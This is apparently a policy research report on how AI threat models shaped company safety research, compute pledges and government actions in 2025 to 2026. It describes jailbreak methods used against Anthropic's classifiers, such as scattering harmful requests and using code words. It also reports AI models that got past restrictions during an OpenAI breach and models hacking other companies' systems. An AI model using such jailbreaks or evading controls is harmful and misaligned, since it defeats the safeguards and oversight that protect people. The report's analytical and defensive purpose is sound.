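OpenAI is probably best placed to supply part of the missing count. After the breach, it searched records of millions of past training and test runs for signs of misbehaviour. It could compare the cases it found with its security logs and publish how often staff had noticed a model getting past its restrictions and let the run continue.

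## Do threat models steer research and spending?

Threat models have steered some of the companies' safety research. The clearest case is the set of classifiers Anthropic built to block help with weapons. There is much less evidence that threat models determine how much a company spends on safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to research on one stated threat, but the researchers reportedly never received it.

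### From a threat model to a filter

Anthropic's safety framework has had a threshold for weapons since September 2023. In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards its teams were building for models that reached it, including classifiers that would score an answer while the model was still writing it. Three months later, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported a working version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In a footnote, they say they did the work as part of the company's commitments under the framework.

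The threat model also shaped the test. Since a novice would need help with many steps and couldn't tell good advice from bad, Sharma and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks. They gave testers ten questions about weapons and asked them to find one technique that would get detailed answers to all ten.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to jailbreak the prototype and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then trained a more practical version, which had not been through the same human test. In an automated test, it blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and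 refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the difference in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Testers later found two weaknesses. They could scatter a harmful request across innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. This worked better but used 50 percent more compute, so their final system first screens traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic on to the full classifier.

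| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Overhead fell sharply, to roughly 1 percent in the final system, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The gain in protection is less certain, because testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first system's rate, they would be expected to find about four, but they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Anthropic also advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, but this is relative to the 0.38 percent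 refusal rate in the 2025 paper. Compared with the first system in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

Human testers may also miss a lot. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the people it pays to do the same. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed one or two days, while the people had weeks or months. A well-equipped attacker could presumably build something similar, so a classifier that survives a bounty programme may be easier to break than its survival suggests. Anthropic can also use the system to find weaknesses before attackers do.

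The threshold came first, then the plan, then the research, so the threat model probably caused the first version. The threat model explains the second version less well, because any company would want to reduce a 23.7 percent overhead.

When this research isn't finished, some customers get a less useful model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. The threat model led to this work, but Anthropic released Fable 5 before finishing it, so biologists had to wait to use the model for most of their questions.

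### Anthropic's public goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives dates for work that the company considers important to its threat models. The table tracks these goals from February to 19 October 2026 and is based on the Roadmap and Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

| Goal | Target | Outcome by 19 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
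| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Plan a high-security research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
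| Systematically check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met almost three months early |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a broad set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

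Anthropic also added two policy goals in October, on embedded outside evaluators and on the pace of AI development.

This is a fairly good record, though Anthropic sets and grades the goals itself. GovAI describes the Roadmap as detailed, while Mowshowitz calls it mostly "very high level", and each is right about different parts of it. It would be clear if Anthropic failed to meet its goal of beating the bounty hunters. The grade "broadly achieved" is harder to check, particularly when the original plan included physical security and Anthropic spent most of its effort testing how much the restrictions would slow people down.

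Anthropic moved the May deadline because it wanted the same staff to work on everyday security, which it thought would reduce risk more. It also doubted then that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The project may have changed Anthropic's mind, but models also broke into other companies' systems that summer, which could explain the change too.

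Companies sometimes continue work after dropping the goal for it. In May, Anthropic declined to set a new goal on data retention, saying that other internal processes would advance the work. A month later it released Fable 5 on the condition that users let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, which makes misuse easier to detect. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators then withheld their private test questions from the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention among the model's problems during a weak quarter for the company. Anthropic therefore probably lost some business because of this safeguard, even though it had no public goal to meet.

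The retired goal is more concerning. Anthropic had planned to review samples of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants the model to behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the reviews found nothing that existing checks had missed, which is a sensible reason. But it also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. Since October the Roadmap has had no dated goal devoted to alignment, even though Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The planned central records would help staff notice when a model behaves badly but wouldn't improve its behavior.

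### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI warned that such systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

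Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

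The promise was weaker than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year. If its computing power grew as fast, 20 percent of the 2023 total would be under 7 percent of the total a year later and about 2 percent after two years. OpenAI could have kept its promise while devoting only a small part of its computing power to the threat. It also published no accounts that would let outsiders check.

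In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. It also disbanded a small Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A company can continue a closed team's work by moving the staff into groups that build products, where they may have more influence. But the work is then harder to follow from outside, and nobody has the main job of objecting when the resources for it don't arrive.

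Leike joined Anthropic and is an author of both classifier papers. Anthropic's policy at the time required the classifiers for a product release, whereas no release depended on Superalignment, which was a research programme. That difference may explain more than any difference in how seriously the two companies took their threat models.

### Computing power, money and staff

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research carried out by AI systems took about 12 percent, and the two categories may overlap.

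One week is a small sample, and a single large training run could change the share a lot. The figure presumably also leaves out the classifiers, which run on customers' conversations and so aren't research. Much safety research, such as reading transcripts or designing a test, mostly takes people's time and needs little computing power, so the 6 percent figure doesn't measure safety's share of the effort.

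By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of that had gone to research, 6 percent would be about $600 million for the quarter. The true amount must be well below that, because Anthropic also uses its computers to serve customers.

Anthropic doesn't seem short of cash. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares in October. He also thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, though a company has obvious reasons to reassure investors. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. This suggests that its current split depends on what competitors do as well as on how serious it thinks the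 risks are.

Figures for staff are even less complete. The second classifier paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, some of whom worked on it only part-time. In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, without giving a total for either its safety staff or its researchers. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published a figure comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent share of research computing. OpenAI's monitoring overhead isn't comparable because it covers models that are already running.

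### What research papers reveal about priorities

Companies' publications also show what they work on. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest groups of papers were on improving the human feedback used in training and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The researchers found few or no papers on the risks of many AI systems interacting, on deliberately building misaligned models to study them, or on designs that would be safe from the start, and they didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to do this work.

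Most of the detail in the companies' frameworks was about biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, so the papers look like a poor match. Some of the mismatch comes from the way people sort papers, because a method can serve several threat models at once, or none. Interpretability research, for example, isn't about weapons, but Anthropic's probe, which now helps block questions about weapons, builds on it.

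Counts also miss work that companies have good reasons to keep private. Sharma and colleagues left out details of their classifiers to protect the system, and work on security against theft is likely to go unpublished for the same reason. Anthropic's report on data retention was internal, and it published some tests on deliberately misaligned models in its Risk Reports, where a search for papers might miss them. A short paper and a year's work by 29 people each add one to the total. This count also ended before any company had activated ASL-3, so it is weak evidence of what the companies do now.

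### When the research comes first

A company may also list the threats that it already knows how to study. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly limits tracking to abilities that the company can measure. The rule is practical, since a threshold that nobody can test is not much use. But a serious danger can stay off the list because nobody has invented a test for it, and staff then have less reason to invent one.

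Weapons advice is unusually easy to test for. Staff can list forbidden topics, write eight or ten questions and have a model grade the answers. They can't as easily write questions that show whether a model would slowly mislead the people who depend on it. This difference, along with the number of people a weapon could kill, may partly explain why safeguards against weapons advice have been the most developed.

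Anthropic built its classifiers to meet a standard that they now help define. The Roadmap describes adequate protection for today's models as safeguards at least as robust as the company's first constitutional classifiers. Its plan for novel weapons also starts from these protections, and the same tool may well work there. Staff can easily adapt the classifiers to a new subject by rewriting the constitution and retraining them.

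The prototype for verifying outputs is a counterexample. Anthropic worried that sophisticated attackers might secretly alter a model after training, and it started the project when there was no known attack of that kind and no existing product to adapt. By October 2026 it was attaching digital signatures to all the text passing between its internal systems, which has so far exposed one harmless error.

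## Do governments act on AI threat models?

Governments have acted on AI threat models, usually soon after an alarming event, but they have rarely published an explanation of the danger. The US government has intervened most forcefully. In June 2026 its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for 19 days. California can fine companies that break their own safety frameworks, and the European Union can fine those that manage severe risks badly, but neither is publicly known to have done so. Britain tests models but has no law requiring companies to cooperate.

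The table compares the four main federal actions in the United States.

| Action | Danger given as the reason | What companies had to do | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Report on models above a computing threshold | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | "New national security considerations" | Nothing compulsory | Framework reportedly finished in August, but not published |
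| Export controls, 12 June 2026 | Not published | Get a licence before any foreigner used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Several kinds of risk, with no finding about any of them | Nothing compulsory | First deadlines on 31 December |

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may happen before they act. American policy since 2023 has had both problems.

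### A computing threshold and its repeal

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included a threat model in its definitions. The order covered AI models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Officials couldn't test for these abilities before a model existed, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), explain how it protected the model's weights, and share its safety test results.

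Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a threshold based on that amount is easy to apply. But computing power is an even poorer guide to danger than a model's ability is, since a better-trained small model can outperform a larger one.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by a think tank critical of Trump, cites his campaign promise to repeal the order, which the campaign described as "dangerous" and a hindrance to innovation. That objection didn't depend on any finding that the risks were smaller than Biden's officials had thought. The order had never required a company to delay a model, so the repeal mainly deprived the government of information.

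### Early access to new models

Within 17 months Trump had signed a new order. PPC Land, a trade news site, says it closely mirrors the requirement he had revoked, except that it is voluntary. The main cause was probably Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was working with officials on the new approach about two weeks after that announcement.

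On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with several developers for access to their models before release, according to EY. Later that month, Trump postponed signing a similar order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. He signed the final version on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that the May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the tests take, so 30 days looks like a compromise. It is probably enough for the kind of testing METR did on Opus 5.5 in 10 business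 days. It would be too short for anything like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, but the order doesn't cover biology.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based only on its hacking skill, as measured by classified tests. The ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger that companies have studied most, would not make a model covered.

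The order's measures against cyberattacks follow from a recognisable threat model. If attackers will soon find software flaws faster, defenders need to find and fix them first. The order gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that checks reported flaws and coordinates repairs. Its firm deadlines apply to the government, and it explicitly rules out compulsory licensing of new models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach".

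### Two models withdrawn by order

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company that no foreigner could use either model without a licence. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

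The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had described a jailbreak to the company only verbally. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, said the order reportedly came after Amazon shared a report that made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model. If these results are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would have done little to stop Chinese hackers from doing what Amazon's report described.

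Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have feared that the same trick would unlock more dangerous abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could settle this by publishing what it had found before 12 June.

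The legal grounds didn't fit the danger well either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

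Some observers suspected a different motive. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The suspicion weakened a little on 26 June, when the government asked OpenAI, before launch, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, and it came after launch.

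Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls four days later. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

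The government changed a release in this case, and did so more abruptly than any company's framework has. The public evidence suggests that the government responded to a small finding with a very large restriction. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. It also concedes that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

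Kessler's testimony supports the claim about licensing. A congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, and Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably feel it has to comply with a government request.

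The administration reportedly finished the framework for early access in early August but declined to publish it. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, released a coalition letter asking Trump to make it public. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because companies could otherwise train models to do badly on them and attackers could learn which abilities officials fear most. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether the government is reviewing their model. Without such a measure, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

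### An accord with deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of the summer's incidents. Six companies signed it on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

- controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
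- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical risks, and asks companies to make sure their models don't hack other systems. It doesn't assess how likely these risks are or set a risk level at which a company should stop. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

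Public opinion may have mattered as much as the incidents. In a September poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Congressional elections were five weeks away.

The accord had no dates at first. In October the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review them. *White House says AI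 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

OpenAI already had an internal safety panel and a board safety committee, so parts of the list require little change from it. The auditors could matter more, since companies have almost always decided for themselves whether their models crossed a threshold. But each company chooses its own auditor and writes the standards the auditor checks, so an auditor could approve a company that fully meets a low standard.

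### How state laws make company promises binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law doesn't set its own capability thresholds for dangerous models. The state's attorney general can take a company to court for breaking commitments it could once have dropped quietly, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

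California's AI safety law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers and is trivial for the leading companies. A lawsuit could still hurt a company that is trying to sell shares or win government contracts. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

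Penalising a company for breaking its own rules also gives it a reason to write weaker ones. For example, the framework OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53 leaves out the company's voluntary promise to halt development of a Critical model. So when OpenAI found in August that Astra might be Critical, California probably couldn't enforce the company's strictest rule.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, works in much the same way. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

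### What California did after the Hugging Face breach

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the breach, the most serious AI incident of the law's first year. The law generally requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and OpenAI's models had hurt nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

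Lawmakers had assumed that a loss of control would injure people. The breach was an earlier, milder form of the same danger, and a regulator would most want to hear about the danger at that stage. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap in it a mistake.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) links this reversal to the breach. OpenAI wanted the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to secure their systems better throughout development. These requirements would address the actual gap in the law. OpenAI was already paying for these measures, so a law would impose the same costs on its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could protect OpenAI from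 smaller rivals but might also be necessary.

The watchdog group the Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first complaint, in February, was about missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The second, in September after Astra's release, was that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The second complaint is easier to check because it depends on whether OpenAI published the assessments, while the first depends on what "long-range autonomy" means.

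California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). One of the suit's claims is that the company is a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

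States have used public nuisance, an old legal doctrine, against polluters and opioid makers. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on whether an event meets SB 53's definition of an incident, and a court can order a defendant to end the nuisance as well as pay. The case could also force OpenAI to explain why its staff kept the tests running after the June and July warnings. No court had ruled on the claims by early December, and no company is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

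### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold set in 2023. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Every signatory must analyse four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

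Under the Code, a signatory must write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two. Unlike California's definition, the five-day rule doesn't depend on anyone being hurt.

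Signing the EU's code of practice is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties in the AI Act apply either way. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Companies that sign still choose their own thresholds, as they do in California, but European officials, unlike California's, see the reasoning behind each decision and can ask for more.

The European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than California's $1 million. There is no public record of a fine in the first four months, but a contested case would normally take longer than that, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission is reluctant to impose fines.

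Before August, the Commission had to rely on persuasion. It confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, nearly eight weeks after the company announced the model. American officials had been discussing the model with Anthropic since April, so European regulators got to the most worrying model later, even though their rules were more complete.

### Britain tests models without a law

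Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has probably done more to test threat models than any other public body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that leading models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. By then, the institute had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although its experts took far longer to break the best-protected ones. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch, and companies have fixed flaws it found in earlier models.

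Companies give the institute access voluntarily, and it can't delay a release. The government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but no bill has followed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

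The current prime minister, Andy Burnham, gives a different reason. In a speech on 30 November 2026, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for a British bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*.

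This argument has some merit, because British law can't stop an American company from training a model in America, and a company could respond to strict rules by launching later in Britain or not at all. A law might also make companies less willing to cooperate with the institute, which depends on that cooperation for its access. But neither point is a reason to leave that access without legal protection. A short bill could require companies to let the institute test any model before they sell it in Britain, and it wouldn't need to wait for a treaty. Burnham's warning about how soon the danger might arrive also makes waiting harder to justify.

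### A finding with a remedy ready

In December 2026, the US government responded quickly to a danger that AI companies had found. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced that unreleased models at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement, which did not name the algorithms or describe the methods.

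Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it involved algorithms in current use. Neither the companies nor the British agency saw an immediate threat to the public.

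Officials had several advantages here that they lacked with other AI dangers. Other experts could check the mathematics, so nobody had to rely on a survey of staff or guess what a failed test meant. A remedy also existed already, because the United States had published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024, and the new weaknesses don't affect those standards. Operators of government networks had been preparing to switch for years, so the NSA only had to ask them to do it sooner.

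The June export controls also followed a specific finding, which the government acted on within days. But officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was and no standard response to one, so they restricted the whole model. They lifted the restriction once Anthropic had built a classifier for that jailbreak and made its other promises. Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

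A specific finding therefore seems to help a government act quickly, and a ready remedy helps it avoid overreacting. Two cases can't establish this, and they differ in other ways. The cryptographic weaknesses threatened the government's own secrets, which is a strong reason to act whatever the remedy. The cost of fixing them also falls mostly on the people who run networks. Nobody had to ask an AI company to give up a product or stop training a model. For a model that might deceive its developers, the finding would be less certain, and the only remedy might be a pause.

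Urging networks to switch is also easier than switching, because banks, hospitals and government agencies have to find every place where they use the old algorithms and replace them without breaking anything. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more engineers to spare than most hospitals, have moved their own deadline up to the first half of 2027.

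## How often do formal risk analyses change decisions in other fields, and why are they set aside?

Formal risk analyses in other fields seldom reverse a decision, but they often change its details. British planning officers thought that one of 40 sampled decisions would have gone the other way without an environmental assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the US, agrees with its expert advisers almost nine times in ten. These figures differ in large part because researchers counted different things.

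### Environmental assessments in Britain

A developer who wants to build something large, such as a power station, often has to carry out and pay for an assessment of its environmental effects first. A planning officer at the local authority uses the assessment when recommending whether to allow the project. The organisation that wants to go ahead is responsible for the analysis, as it is with AI system cards.

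Wood and Jones (1997), in *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions*, studied 40 of these decisions by reading the documents and interviewing the people involved. They described the effect as "gradual rather than a revolutionary" one. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, a review of research on these assessments, give the planning officers' answers:

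- **Different decision without the assessment:** 3 percent (one case).
- **Same decision, but the assessment helped in other ways:** 50 percent. For example, it supplied information that officers could use to set conditions on the project.
- **No difference:** 47 percent.

The officers were much more positive when asked a broader question, with about 35 percent saying the assessment had a "substantial" or "considerable" influence on their recommendation. Even this figure may be too high, because Wood and Jones found no trace of that influence in the summary reports that went to decision-makers. An AI company that says a threat model "informed" a release is making a similarly broad claim, which could be true even if the company would have made the same decision without the threat model.

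A Dutch government study of ten assessments shows how much measured effectiveness depends on the method. When researchers looked only for effects visible in the project documents, they judged 20 percent of the assessments effective. The figure rose to 40 percent when they also reconstructed what had happened, and to 60 percent when they relied on the opinions of the people involved. Ten cases are very few, but the threefold difference must come from the method because the assessments were the same.

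Assessments seem to affect the design of projects more than whether they go ahead. Developers modified about two-thirds of the projects in Wood and Jones's sample before or after submitting the assessment. According to Cashmore and colleagues, most such changes are fairly minor "fine tuning" rather than, say, a new location. In an international survey, 72 percent of respondents thought assessments were very or moderately influential in setting the conditions for a project. More than half of the respondents belonged to the professional association for impact assessment, which may have inclined them to rate assessments favorably.

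Similarly, AI companies have usually added safeguards to a model and released it. Going ahead with conditions attached doesn't show whether the conditions were good enough. A planning officer may approve a quarry with limits on dust because the limits solve the problem, or because the area would lose too many jobs if the quarry were refused.

Cashmore and colleagues suspect that timing is one reason assessments have so little influence. The assessment is usually a separate report that describes the project at one moment. The developer keeps redesigning the project, so the report may be out of date by the time it reaches the planning officer. The officers weren't hostile to the analysis. In a later survey of 58 of them, 67 percent thought assessments should have a large influence, and 28 percent thought they did.

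The count also leaves out projects that nobody proposed. A developer who knows that an assessment will show a site to be terrible may choose another one, and researchers who interview planning officers would not hear about it. Cashmore and colleagues cite some evidence of this deterrent effect but think it would be extremely hard to measure. AI companies' own tests could have a similar hidden effect if the companies avoid training a kind of model because they expect it to fail.

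### Economic analysis of American regulations

Since 1981, American presidents have required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of each major new regulation. The president's budget office reviews the analysis and can ask for changes. In 2006 it accepted 69 percent of 600 proposed rules with changes and 27 percent without. These percentages don't measure how much the reviews influenced the rules, because a change could be anything from a new safety limit to a reworded paragraph.

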